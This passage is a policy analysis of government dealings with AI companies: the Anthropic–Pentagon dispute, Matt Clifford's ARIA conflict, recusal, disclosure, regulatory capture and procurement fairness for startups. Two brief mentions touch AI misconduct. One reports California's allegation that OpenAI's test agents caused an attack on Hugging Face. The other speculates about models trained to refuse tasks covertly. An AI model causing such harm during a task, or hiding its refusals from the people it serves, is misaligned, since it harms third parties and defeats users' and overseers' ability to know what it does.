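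On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

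For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while civilian agencies can use the model. Two weeks after the petition, Anthropic announced its 40% discount on Claude with GSA, while another part of the US government was defending its right to treat the company as a security risk.

The dispute has hurt both sides. The Pentagon lost a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million and told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The government's main leverage was its power to frighten away the company's other customers.

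The case may also discourage openness. Anthropic had put its limits in a contract, where officials could read and dispute them. If other companies conclude that doing this is dangerous, some will drop their limits, and others may train their models to refuse certain tasks without saying so. The Pentagon would then have more reason to fear hidden guardrails.

### Contract terms that preserve power

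A government keeps most of its bargaining power by agreeing the terms for later years before the contract starts. The contract can cap the price after the discount ends, preferably as a price per completed task, so that a model that uses more tokens doesn't cost more. It can also require the supplier to hand over data, instructions and usage records in an open format for a stated fee. In the worked example, a term that cut the cost of leaving from £1.5 million to £600,000 would have been worth up to £300,000 a year.

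A break clause is useful only if the buyer has an alternative. The NHS can leave its Palantir contract in February 2027, but a replacement for a national data platform would take time to buy or build, so the committee wanted an exit plan first. A department has more chances to use its bargaining power if it signs shorter contracts, approves a second supplier, or includes Clifford's contemplation clauses, which oblige a supplier to keep adopting newer technology.

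A company needs different protection, and can ask for a list of permitted and prohibited uses that neither side can change alone, as well as notice, reasons and a chance to reply before the government ends the contract. The "all lawful uses" clause instead leaves every decision about use to the government. A company that wants limits will therefore have more influence before it signs, although the government can still choose another company without disruption at that point.

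An agreed test could settle some disagreements about use. Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare largely because Claude wasn't reliable enough, so the two sides could in principle have kept the ban until the model passed trials both accepted. A test wouldn't have settled the surveillance dispute, which was about what the law should allow.

No contract can fully protect a company from a government willing to use its statutory powers, and if the September ruling stands, those powers are broad. But a contract can make an ordinary separation easier. The Pentagon wanted up to six more months of Claude while it moved to other models, and Amodei had offered to help with the move. A clause guaranteeing six months of paid supply after either side ended the agreement would have given the Pentagon time to replace Claude and allowed Anthropic to leave without giving up its limits.

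## What conflicts of interest arise inside government?

The US government has treated Anthropic as both a supplier and a security risk, which shows how a state's different roles in dealing with AI companies can conflict. Individual officials can have conflicts too, for example if someone who helps to set AI policy takes a job with an AI company. A conflict of interest exists whenever someone with a public duty has another reason to decide one way, even if they ignore that reason. It is therefore not misconduct in itself, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the reason affected the decision.

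### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

The best-documented personal case is that of Matt Clifford, who proposed the standing partnerships. He became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's public funder of high-risk research, in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He later wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised Keir Starmer on AI. *Starmer's AI tsar to step down after six months in the role* (Milmo, 2025) reported that Clifford would leave the adviser's post in July 2025 for personal reasons. He stayed on as chair of ARIA.

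In September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. Anthropic told The Stack that he would join its 70-person policy and global affairs team. He planned to remain chair of ARIA. Most of the dates below come from a letter from the science minister to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (McDonald, 2026).

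| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic |
| August | The department agreed rules that would let him remain chair of ARIA |
| 2 September | His new job became public |
| 4 September | Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, objected in a letter to the government |
| 6 September | Clifford decided to resign as chair, and announced it the next day |
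| 18 September | McDonald answered the committee |
| 6 November | End of the transition period, during which Clifford stayed as chair under stricter rules |

Onwurah objected to Clifford holding both jobs. In her letter, which the House of Commons published, she wrote that ARIA invests taxpayers' money in research, "much of it AI-related or AI-enabled", and called his plan to stay as chair "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect confidence in ARIA's independence, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (staying out of the decisions concerned). Anthropic had said that the new role would not conflict with his work at ARIA, according to *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic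 role* (Figueiredo, 2026).

McDonald replied that officials had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and concluded that they could manage it. Under the August rules, Clifford would stay out of decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from gaining an advantage through what he learned at ARIA. McDonald did not say whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to resolve, but he asked officials to look for ways to improve how his department, then only weeks old, handled conflicts.

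In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), a second committee chair, Liam Byrne, asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves from senior policy roles to technology companies. McDonald's letter to Onwurah describes the safeguards in some detail but doesn't give the criteria officials used to decide that they were enough.

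Clifford said he was stepping down so that his job at Anthropic wouldn't distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the known facts fitted either account. No source reports that Clifford misused information from ARIA or steered any decision towards Anthropic. He had told officials about the job a month before it became public. The MPs mainly criticised the government for agreeing to the arrangement.

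The assessment also came at an awkward time, because DSIT, which had been responsible for ARIA, was being dismantled that summer. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported on 6 August that Onwurah was still asking ministers to confirm where DSIT's teams would go.

### Recusal

Recusal works well when the decisions a person must avoid are rare and easy to identify. If a board member's sister owns a microscope company, the member can leave the room while the board chooses a microscope supplier. Clifford's position was harder because so much of ARIA's research involves AI. A decision to fund a new kind of AI chip, for example, might help Anthropic, its rivals or both.

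McDonald seems to have accepted part of this argument. For the transition period, he told Clifford to stay out of any decision that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. He also said that ARIA should agree no partnerships with Anthropic until Clifford left. This goes beyond recusal because it restricts the whole agency, not just its chair. The restriction probably did ARIA little harm in the two months it applied. But if Clifford had stayed for years, ARIA would have had to turn down useful work with a leading AI company to protect its chair's position.

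Recusal also can't make a chair forget the budgets, research proposals and plans for new programmes they have already seen. McDonald told Clifford not to use such information to help Anthropic and required ARIA to report every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. Those reports could confirm that Clifford had left a meeting, but not that he had kept what he learned as chair out of his advice to his employer.

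### Disclosure

Disclosing a conflict lets other people judge it, though it doesn't remove the conflict. Clifford disclosed his plans to officials, who then had about a month to agree rules before the announcement. MPs and the public learned of the job on 2 September. Anthropic told the media that Clifford would recuse himself from ARIA business concerning the company, but the government explained its safeguards to the committee only on 18 September, after he had resigned.

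Public disclosure had the clearest effect of the safeguards in this case. The department had been satisfied with the arrangement for weeks, but the arrangement ended four days after the public learned of it. The government could have published the rules on the day the job became public. MPs might still have objected, but they would have known what the rules were.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is a set time after leaving a public post when a person may not take certain jobs, or may take them but not lobby former colleagues. This gives inside information time to go out of date and contacts time to weaken. Officials also have less reason to favour a company in the hope of a job, because they would have to wait for it.

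Whether a ban would have delayed Clifford's move to Anthropic depends partly on which public post it runs from. He left the adviser's post about 14 months before he joined Anthropic, so a one-year ban would already have ended, while a two-year ban would have lasted until July 2027. His jobs at ARIA and Anthropic overlapped by about two months. A six-month ban starting when he left ARIA would have kept him from joining Anthropic until May 2027.

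McDonald mentioned no cooling-off period in his letter, and no limit on lobbying after 6 November. A lobbying ban might have been a better fit, because Clifford's job covers most of the world and Anthropic could have kept him away from the British government for a year and still given him plenty to do. The ban would also have addressed Darling's complaint, in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026), that British startups must now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, whose earlier role was to champion them.

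Clifford's move could help a standing partnership, which needs people at the company who understand how government works and what it needs. Few people know that better than he does. The same knowledge also helps a company sell to government and lobby it.

### Why governments hire from AI companies

People also move from AI companies into government. AISI has recruited from the companies whose models it tests, and Collin Burns went from Anthropic to lead CAISI, a post he held for four days.

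The Incubator for AI (i.AI) has about 60 staff and hired most of them from outside the civil service, according to its *About us* page. Former staff now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all of which have memoranda with the British government, as well as at the NHS and the Ministry of Justice. i.AI presents these careers as a reason to join.

The case for this movement is that a government can't judge the technology without people who have built it. An engineer who has trained a large model knows which internal results to ask for and how a company might select flattering ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. Other countries' institutes and independent testers now use AISI's evaluation software, Inspect. The Business,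 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants legal powers over AI companies, also wants to protect AISI's access to talent.

The movement of staff between government and AI companies creates two main risks. The first is that a recruit may still own shares in a former employer. Recusal works well here, because AISI can give the tests of that company's models to somebody else. The second, harder problem is a tester who hopes to work for one of the companies later and avoids annoying it. But testers also have an incentive to be thorough, since a company that wants good security staff will be impressed by someone who found a serious flaw in its model. Engineers can get hired for skill, while policy advisers and contract negotiators are more likely to be hired for contacts and goodwill, so it makes sense to have stricter rules for advisers and negotiators.

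Strict rules for engineers could also be very expensive. Suppose an engineer can earn £300,000 a year at a laboratory or £140,000 in government (both figures are invented). The table shows how much she would give up by spending two years in government and then returning to a laboratory.

| Rule on leaving government | Pay she gives up |
|---|---|
| No waiting period | £320,000 |
| One year's wait on her government salary | £480,000 |
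| One year's wait without pay | £620,000 |

An unpaid wait before joining an AI company almost doubles the money an engineer gives up by working in government. If the wait is paid, the government spends £140,000 on an engineer who is doing no work for it. A narrower rule could let her join most companies immediately but make her wait six months before joining one whose unreleased models she had personally tested. That would protect the most sensitive information, which loses much of its value when the model is released. The rule would have to depend on her own work because AISI tests models from nearly every leading developer, and a rule based on everything it tests would keep her out of almost all of them.

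### Several roles towards one company

Even if every official had a spotless record, the state would still have reasons to want different things from the same company.

| Role of the state | What it wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A good product at a low price | GSA's discounts on ChatGPT and Claude |
| Promoter | Investment and jobs | Britain's AI Growth Zones |
| Investor | A rising share price | The Sovereign AI fund's stakes in Fractile and OLIX |
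| Tester | An accurate result | AISI's tests of unreleased models |
| Regulator | Compliance with the law | The European Commission's powers under the AI Act |
| Litigant | A favourable judgment or settlement | California's lawsuit against OpenAI |

Some of these aims are compatible; a careful customer, for example, wants accurate tests. The British chip contracts create a conflict, because the government both buys from Fractile and OLIX and invests in them. If one of their chips narrowly missed its specification, the government should reject it as a customer, but doing so could reduce the value of its shares. The first phase of the supercomputer isn't due until early 2028, so there is time to give that decision to someone with no responsibility for the investments.

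One person can also hold more than one role. In September 2026, Jade Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). With a senior tester advising it, the taskforce will probably make safer choices about AI in public services, and her dual role is a simple way to get test results to the people who plan those services. But the taskforce might press her for reassurance about a system it has already decided to use.

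### California sues OpenAI and signs a deal with it

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with California that lets state and local agencies use ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and 50% off usage (OpenAI, *Expanding AI access for California's public servants*). The state's attorney general had sued the company only weeks earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). The state says that OpenAI's test agents caused a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and that the company misled the public about its testing.

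California had made a similar half-price deal with Anthropic in the summer, and Claude was the first AI platform on the state's shared portal for IT services. So the state already had another supplier when it signed with OpenAI.

California can accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its AI and still offer ChatGPT to public employees without contradicting itself. The lawsuit concerns test agents and what OpenAI told people about them, and ChatGPT may still be good at summarising documents. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so an agency that likes the discount can't simply call off the case.

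Nothing in the terms suggests a bargain over the lawsuit either. OpenAI had offered the same discount to state and local governments nationwide since September, before California sued. The agreement also has no minimum spend, so the state can stop using ChatGPT without penalty if the case reveals something alarming.

The roles would be harder to keep apart in a settlement. OpenAI might offer California free or discounted ChatGPT, which would save agencies money but make them more dependent on a company the state had just accused of misconduct. Enforceable rules on how OpenAI tests its agents would address the complaint more directly. California also has an economic interest in the outcome because OpenAI is based there. There are no reports that any of this has affected the case.

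### The White House and the American testers

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the testing centre CAISSI (formerly CAISI) would move from the Commerce Department to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre.

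In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details of the arrangement remain uncertain.

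Critics told the AP they feared that the White House would politicise decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or that someone might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

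AISI, now in the Cabinet Office, is also close to the head of government, and its directors wrote to him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). But AISI published the letter, and it is clear which department and minister answer for its work. When the reporting line is informal, Congress may not know whom to question if a finding disappears. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

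The White House also has its own interests in the results. Cairncross's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold their latest models back from AISI. The administration is still defending in court its decision to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so a good result for Claude could embarrass it and a bad one could be useful. There is no evidence that anyone has changed a result for this reason, but an independent tester has to be able to report findings that its own government or the companies dislike.

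### The argument about regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a public body that should oversee an industry comes to serve that industry's interests instead. It can happen without bribery. A few companies care a lot about what the body does, while most citizens hardly notice it, so officials hear mostly from the companies. Officials also depend on the companies for information, and some hope to work for them later. After enough meetings, officials may start to see problems the way the companies do and sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public.

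Standing partnerships seem likely to produce these conditions because they depend on frequent private meetings with a few large companies. AISI isn't a regulator, but the argument still applies because AISI relies on the companies' goodwill for access.

The evidence on AISI is mostly reassuring. Its trends report was unflattering about every developer's safeguards, though it didn't name the companies, which spared them much embarrassment. AISI may have left the names out for good security reasons or to keep the companies happy, and an outsider can't tell which.

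The usual reply is that if AISI's engineers didn't talk to the companies, they would get models later, understand them less well and miss flaws that the companies could still have fixed.

Parliament can miss important information when it is distant from AI companies. Anthropic let the non-profit METR study internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR published its report with some passages removed, and Byrne asked Anthropic for the full text. On 4 December 2026, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the missing information could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

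Byrne answered within hours in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that keeping a secret from competitors didn't require keeping it from a parliamentary committee. His committee could criticise Anthropic freely because it had no access to lose, but it couldn't see the evidence, which METR had seen but couldn't share in full.

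Testers need close contact with developers, but that doesn't mean the same officials should also negotiate purchases, attract investment or decide whether to punish a company. An engineer can discuss test results with a company every day without having any say over its contracts.

### Separate bodies

The most direct remedy for conflicting roles is to give them to different organisations, as California does with its attorney general and its agencies. Each organisation can then pursue its own aim, and disagreements become visible, but the organisations may not share what they know. Britain now has AISI and the officials who promote AI adoption in one department, so ministers can settle disagreements between them in private.

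Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not lead the public sector's use of AI, mainly because that would stretch its technical staff too thinly. But they want it to help write procurement requirements for firms that check AI systems, especially in critical national infrastructure. They also want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, which the government thinks could be worth almost £20 billion a year by 2030. That support would make AISI partly a promoter of the industry, and it might hesitate to criticise firms it had helped to build. Their proposal partly addresses this by having a separate body, the UK Accreditation Service, certify the firms.

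### Statutory independence

A statute can protect a testing body from both ministers and companies by giving it a budget, a director who is hard to dismiss and a duty to report to Parliament. Independence without a statute is easier to lose. The AP describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but that status evidently did not prevent the request to report to the White House.

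The Tony Blair Institute described media reports of a planned British AI bill that would make AISI an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. But in July 2025, when an MP asked about statutory powers for AISI, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By September 2026 the government's position was more open. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Byrne's committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

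If Parliament made AISI independent but gave it no right to test models, AISI would be better protected from ministers but would rely on the companies just as much. It might even have less influence over them, because a company may try harder to please a team that works for the Prime Minister. Independence from ministers also doesn't prevent personal conflicts of interest. ARIA operates separately from its sponsoring department but still needed rules to manage its chair's conflicts.

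### Publishing meetings and results

Publication costs less than the other remedies and works with any structure. If departments published every meeting with an AI company, including those held by officials below ministerial level, anyone could see which companies had the most meetings and who represented them. MPs could then check whether a former adviser was lobbying old colleagues without relying on the adviser's word. The entries would need to give the specific subject, since "to discuss AI" is too vague to be useful.

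Test results are harder to publish. Some would help attackers, and others contain commercial secrets of the kind Anthropic wanted to protect in the METR report. Byrne's proposal to give a committee confidential access could cover much of this material, if MPs had technical advisers who could understand it.

For each major model, AISI could publish the date it received access, how long it had before release, whether the company let it test without safeguards, and whether it recommended a delay. Publishing these facts would carry little risk because they would reveal almost nothing about how the model works. If AISI had to publish them within, say, 60 days of every release, Parliament could tell from a missing entry that a company had withheld a model or that someone in government had withheld a result.

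## How can partnerships stay fair to rival suppliers and startups?

A public record of meetings would also help the companies that weren't invited. A company in a standing partnership can learn what a department needs long before a tender opens, help write the specification, and then advise on whether its own product works. By the time rivals see the tender, they may have little chance of winning. Procurement law in Britain, the EU and the United States covers much of this, but most of the rules apply only once a public body is preparing to buy, and the important conversation may have happened a year earlier.

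An organisational conflict of interest exists when a supplier's other work for a public body gives it an unfair advantage or biases its advice. It can exist even if no official owns shares in the company or hopes to work there.

### How a private conversation can decide a tender

*Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists the three forms of this conflict that American case law recognises: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity and biased ground rules. A single AI project can involve all three.

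Suppose a department wants to decide claims for carers' benefits faster. It has an MoU with Larch, a large AI developer whose engineers meet officials every month. Brindle, a startup, makes a good tool for reading documents but has no MoU.

In April, officials tell Larch that their staff lose the most time matching payslips and doctors' letters that arrive weeks apart. They also show its engineers 200 anonymised cases. The department opens a tender the following January and gives bidders six weeks. By then Larch has had nine months to build a tool and try it on real cases, while Brindle is only just hearing about the problem, so the two companies have had unequal access to information.

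In October the department asks Larch what the specification should include. Larch's engineers suggest giving marks for the number of pages a tool can read at once. They sincerely think this is important, and their model happens to be very good at it. Brindle's tool reads documents in batches, but it gets more cases right and costs less. The suggestion changes the winner, so the ground rules are biased:

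| Marks out of 100 | Larch | Brindle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 | 90 |
| Price | 60 | 80 |
| Pages read at once | 100 | 40 |
| Total if accuracy counts for 70% and price for 30% | 74 | 87 |
| Total if accuracy counts for 40%, price for 30% and pages for 30% | 80 | 72 |

Larch wins and tries its tool in two offices. The department has few AI specialists, so it asks Larch's engineers to help judge whether the tool is accurate enough to use nationwide. The engineers also have to decide which mistakes count as serious, and Larch will earn much more if they approve the tool. This impairs their objectivity, even if they are honest.

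Each problem needs its own remedy. Even if Brindle had received the 200 cases in April, it could still have lost because of the marks for pages. A fair marking scheme wouldn't have stopped Larch from assessing its own tool.

### Britain's Procurement Act

The October conversation is clearly preliminary market engagement, so the department must normally publish a notice about it. An official training text, *Module 3 procurement procedures*, describes this notice as the main change from the old rules on early talks. But the department can publish the notice shortly before the tender, which would help Brindle very little. The April conversation may not count as market engagement if officials were only describing their work and had no purchase in mind.

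The duty to exclude a supplier whose unfair advantage can't be removed applies to direct awards as well as competitions, under Part 3 of the Act, *Award of public contracts and procedures*. However, the department itself decides whether the advantage exists, and it has reasons to be lenient, because excluding Larch would mean admitting that it mishandled the talks and losing the bidder that understands the problem best.

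The threat of exclusion also makes companies less willing to share information. Taylor Wessing advises suppliers to be careful about sharing too much in early talks, so a department may hear least from the companies that take the rules most seriously.

The Act has separate duties on conflicts of interest. Section 83 of the *Procurement Act 2023* (2023) requires a buyer to prepare a conflicts assessment before publishing a tender, recording the conflicts it has found and what it is doing about them. *Procurement in a nutshell*, by the law firm Ward Hadaway, explains that anyone who influences a decision in a procurement counts as acting in that procurement, and that a relevant interest may be personal, professional or financial. A Larch engineer who helps to write the specification therefore very probably has a conflict, because her employer wants the contract. The department must take all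 reasonable steps to stop this from giving Larch an unfair advantage, and must exclude Larch if it can't.

But these duties apply to what the official guidance, *Conflicts of Interest*, calls a "covered procurement", and an MoU isn't one. A department can sign an MoU and hold monthly meetings under it without a conflicts assessment. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out that when there is an assessment, the buyer has to confirm that it exists but doesn't have to publish it. Brindle can therefore find out that the department assessed conflicts, but not whether it considered Larch.

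Brindle can sue if the department breaks these rules. The remedies are in Part 9 of the Act, which has its own chapter in Trowers & Hamlins' *The Procurement Act 2023 Essential Guide*. A court can award damages or, if the department hasn't yet signed the contract, set aside its decision. Brindle generally has to start a claim within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the problem. But it can't sue over a meeting it doesn't know about, and a startup may not want to sue a department it hopes to sell to later.

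### The EU's rules on advice from bidders

Article 40 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) lets a public body ask companies for advice before a tender, provided that this doesn't distort competition or break the principles of non-discrimination and transparency. Article 41 covers any bidder that has advised the public body, "whether in the context of Article 40 or not". That suits standing partnerships better than the British rule does, because it applies however officials classified the meeting.

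The public body must give other bidders the relevant information that the adviser received, and enough time to use it. In the example, Brindle would get the 200 cases and probably more than six weeks. Exclusion is a last resort. The bidder first gets a chance to show that its involvement did not give it an advantage that distorts competition, as the law firm CMS explains in *Europe*. Larch could still argue that it only listened in April, so it neither advised anyone nor helped prepare a tender.

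EU law also lets a public body hold a competition for the relationship itself. Article 31 of the directive, whose full text the European Union publishes in a consolidated version, creates the "innovation partnership", which works as follows:

1. The public body describes a need that no product on the market can meet.
2. Any company may apply, and the public body chooses one or more partners.
3. The partners develop their products in phases, with targets for each phase. The public body can drop a partner after any phase.
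4. The public body can buy the result without another tender if it meets the agreed performance and cost.

Brindle would have had a chance to compete in April, before anyone knew more than anyone else. But an innovation partnership is a contract for a known need, so it can't replace open-ended talks about models that nobody has trained yet. Public bodies have also hardly used it. In January 2025, Sanchez-Graells called experience with it "extremely limited".

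### American rules after the rewrite

American rules are more specific about what happens to a company that helps to write a specification. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026) sets out these limits:

- A contractor that writes complete specifications for an existing type of product can't supply that product for a reasonable period, which lasts at least as long as the first production contract.
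- A contractor that helps to write the description of the work can't then do the work, unless it is the only source, took part in the development and design, or was one of several contractors involved.
- A contractor can't evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards to keep the evaluation objective.

In one of the regulation's examples, which is close to Larch's case, a company wins a contract to write specifications for a data system, and the agency should then exclude it from the first purchase of equipment based on those specifications. An American official can often just check who wrote the specification, whereas a British one has to judge whether an advantage was unfair and unavoidable.

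Larch's lawyers could reasonably reply that the rules are about contractors, and Larch gave its advice free under an MoU. They could also point out that the regulation exempts companies that did the development work, because it treats their head start as unavoidable. An AI company that had built a prototype with an agency could use that exemption. The head of an agency can also waive any of these rules in writing.

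The Trump administration has been rewriting the whole regulation since 2025. Almost all agencies already follow interim texts while the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, makes permanent rules. The conflict rules changed little in the interim version. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9*, told GSA's buyers that the rules would stay, with plain-language edits taking effect on 3 November 2025. The Council proposed a new version of that part of the regulation on 18 September 2026. Comments were due by 19 October, and the law firm Wiley noted in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that the Council had given no date for the final rules.

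The interim text still lacks definitions of the three forms of conflict. Congress told the Council in December 2022 to update them, according to Schwabe's *Understanding the proposed updates to organizational conflict of interest rules*. A proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would have created a new subpart on the subject, but the Council left it out of the 2025 rewrite and promised to issue a policy later. An earlier proposal, from 2011, was withdrawn after ten years.

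The new rules on early talks are encouraging. Under the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, agencies should hold "responsible and constructive exchanges with industry" without giving particular firms an unfair competitive advantage. Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025) quotes Koses's suggestion of a "reverse industry day", at which companies explain their business to officials. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Council proposed a further section on engaging with industry, encouraging agencies to publish draft tenders and requests for information. A published draft would have given Brindle a chance to object to the marks for pages.

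The Council removed every mention of small business from the part on market research, as Washington Technology reported, although Fox Rothschild found that some of the requirements had moved to the part on planning. The law firm PilieroMazza warns in *Market research slimmed down* that agencies in a hurry may unintentionally consult fewer companies.

The order in which agencies must consider products could matter even more. An agency first checks whether a commercial product on an existing government-wide contract would meet its needs. If none would, it considers whether it could change its requirements so that it can use such a contract. It considers other products, including those of startups without a government-wide contract, only after these two steps. This order saves time and money, but it also means that an agency may lawfully change its requirements to suit a company that already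 has a government-wide contract.

### The safeguard in the Google DeepMind memorandum

In their memorandum, DSIT and Google DeepMind promised that taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions. They also declared "no intent" to "undertake activities that could give rise to an organisational conflict of interest" in future procurements. DSIT said that it intended to follow procurement law.

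The clause has some value because it shows that both parties knew about the risk. A rival could quote it if DSIT later let Google shape a tender, and it may make an official hesitate before asking a Google engineer to comment on a draft specification.

But an organisational conflict depends on what a company learned or did, even if nobody intended harm, as in the invented case of Brindle. The memorandum also provides for activities that could easily create a conflict, such as engineering help for departments. If Google's engineers help a department work out what it needs and the department then opens a tender, Google will know more about those needs than its rivals do.

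DSIT also can't fully guarantee its promise that taking part won't disadvantage Google. If the partnership gave Google an unfair advantage that nobody could remove, the Procurement Act would require the buyer to exclude Google, which would then lose the contract because it had taken part. The Act takes priority over a non-binding memorandum, so DSIT's promise to follow the law gives Google's rivals no extra protection.

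A clause that required specific actions would be stronger than one that stated an intention, because auditors could check whether the actions were taken. DSIT could keep a record of every meeting in which officials describe a need, and give that record to the buyer if a tender follows. Google could agree that engineers who help a department define a requirement will not work on the company's bid.

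### Prototypes and made-to-measure tenders

Larch might not need to win a tender, because a loophole lets a company go from a prototype to a full rollout through direct awards. To close it, Sanchez-Graells suggested in his critique of the AI Opportunities Action Plan that the Crown should perhaps own the intellectual property in AI prototypes by default.

That would protect later competition, but it could hurt startups, since some would turn down a contract that took away their intellectual property. A licence might be a reasonable compromise. The firm would own its product, and the department would have the right to share the test data, the results and the connections to its own systems with later bidders.

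Sanchez-Graells also criticised the plan's preference for "competitive flexible procedures". The Act lets each buyer design its own competition, a freedom that Procurement Pathway's *Procurement Act 2023* stresses. He expected this to raise the cost of bidding and lead to litigation, because companies would have to learn new rules each time. If learning the rules costs £10,000 per tender, a firm that bids for eight tenders spends £80,000 on that alone. This sum is trivial for OpenAI but could pay a startup's engineer for a year. Sanchez-Graells proposed a single standard procedure for AI, which would also help local councils with few specialists.

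### Who gets into the room

The trade body UKAI complained that Peter Kyle, as Technology Secretary, was concentrating too much on big tech. At a Google Cloud event in London in 2025, ITPro reported, Kyle replied that he would "plead guilty" to meeting the sector more than his predecessor, Michelle Donelan, had. He put the number at 28 meetings in six months, which he described as about twice a week, though it is closer to once a week. He refused to apologise, saying that meeting technology companies was his job.

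UKAI complained about whom Kyle met, and his reply doesn't address that. The total of 28 meetings doesn't show how many were with startups. He was right that a technology secretary has to know the leading AI companies, since no startup can tell him what OpenAI's next model will do. But this only justifies meetings about what those companies are developing. Startups have as much reason as OpenAI to attend meetings about what a department needs.

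Kyle also promised British companies "large and small" a fair chance of winning contracts whenever possible. ITPro observed that the government's use of AI had so far depended on companies headquartered in the United States. Redbox, an AI assistant for civil servants, let its users choose between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so those three companies competed for users without competition from smaller developers.

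In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had assessed how concentrating its AI partnerships on a few large American companies might affect competition. Kanishka Narayan's answer of 24 March, republished by Parallel Parliament, did not mention an assessment. Narayan said that international companies brought world-leading technology and expertise, and that the government was supporting British firms through its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund and access to public computing power. He added that existing competition and procurement rules applied to AI partnerships, as in other sectors.

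Those rules apply, but procurement law gives rivals very little protection before anyone plans a purchase. Investment and computing power help a startup build a product, but not find out which product a department needs. The R&D Procurement Scheme, which opened five months later, gives smaller firms money and a description of the problem to solve, but so far it covers only a few problems.

### Ways to open up the conversation

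Governments could publish problem statements. If the department had put a page about payslips and doctors' letters online in April, Brindle would have had the same nine months as Larch. Writing the page would take an official a day or two, although the department might be embarrassed to describe its own delays. For more advanced plans, the planned procurement notice is a suitable form that British buyers already have. According to *Module 3 procurement procedures*, it covers the nature of the requirement, the expected date of the tender and, if available, the estimated value.

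An open call goes further by inviting any company to reply. Officials then hear about alternatives, such as Brindle's way of reading in batches, before they write the specification. The main drawback is the time it takes. If 300 companies reply and each reply takes two hours to assess, one official will be busy for about four months. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit keeps the work manageable by asking for short proposals.

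Equal release of briefing material would give Brindle the 200 cases as well as the problem statement. The department would have to release the cases promptly, because waiting until the tender would still leave Brindle nine months behind. It would also have to anonymise them more carefully, because many more people would see them. It could reduce the risk of anyone being identified by letting approved companies test their tools on a secure government computer.

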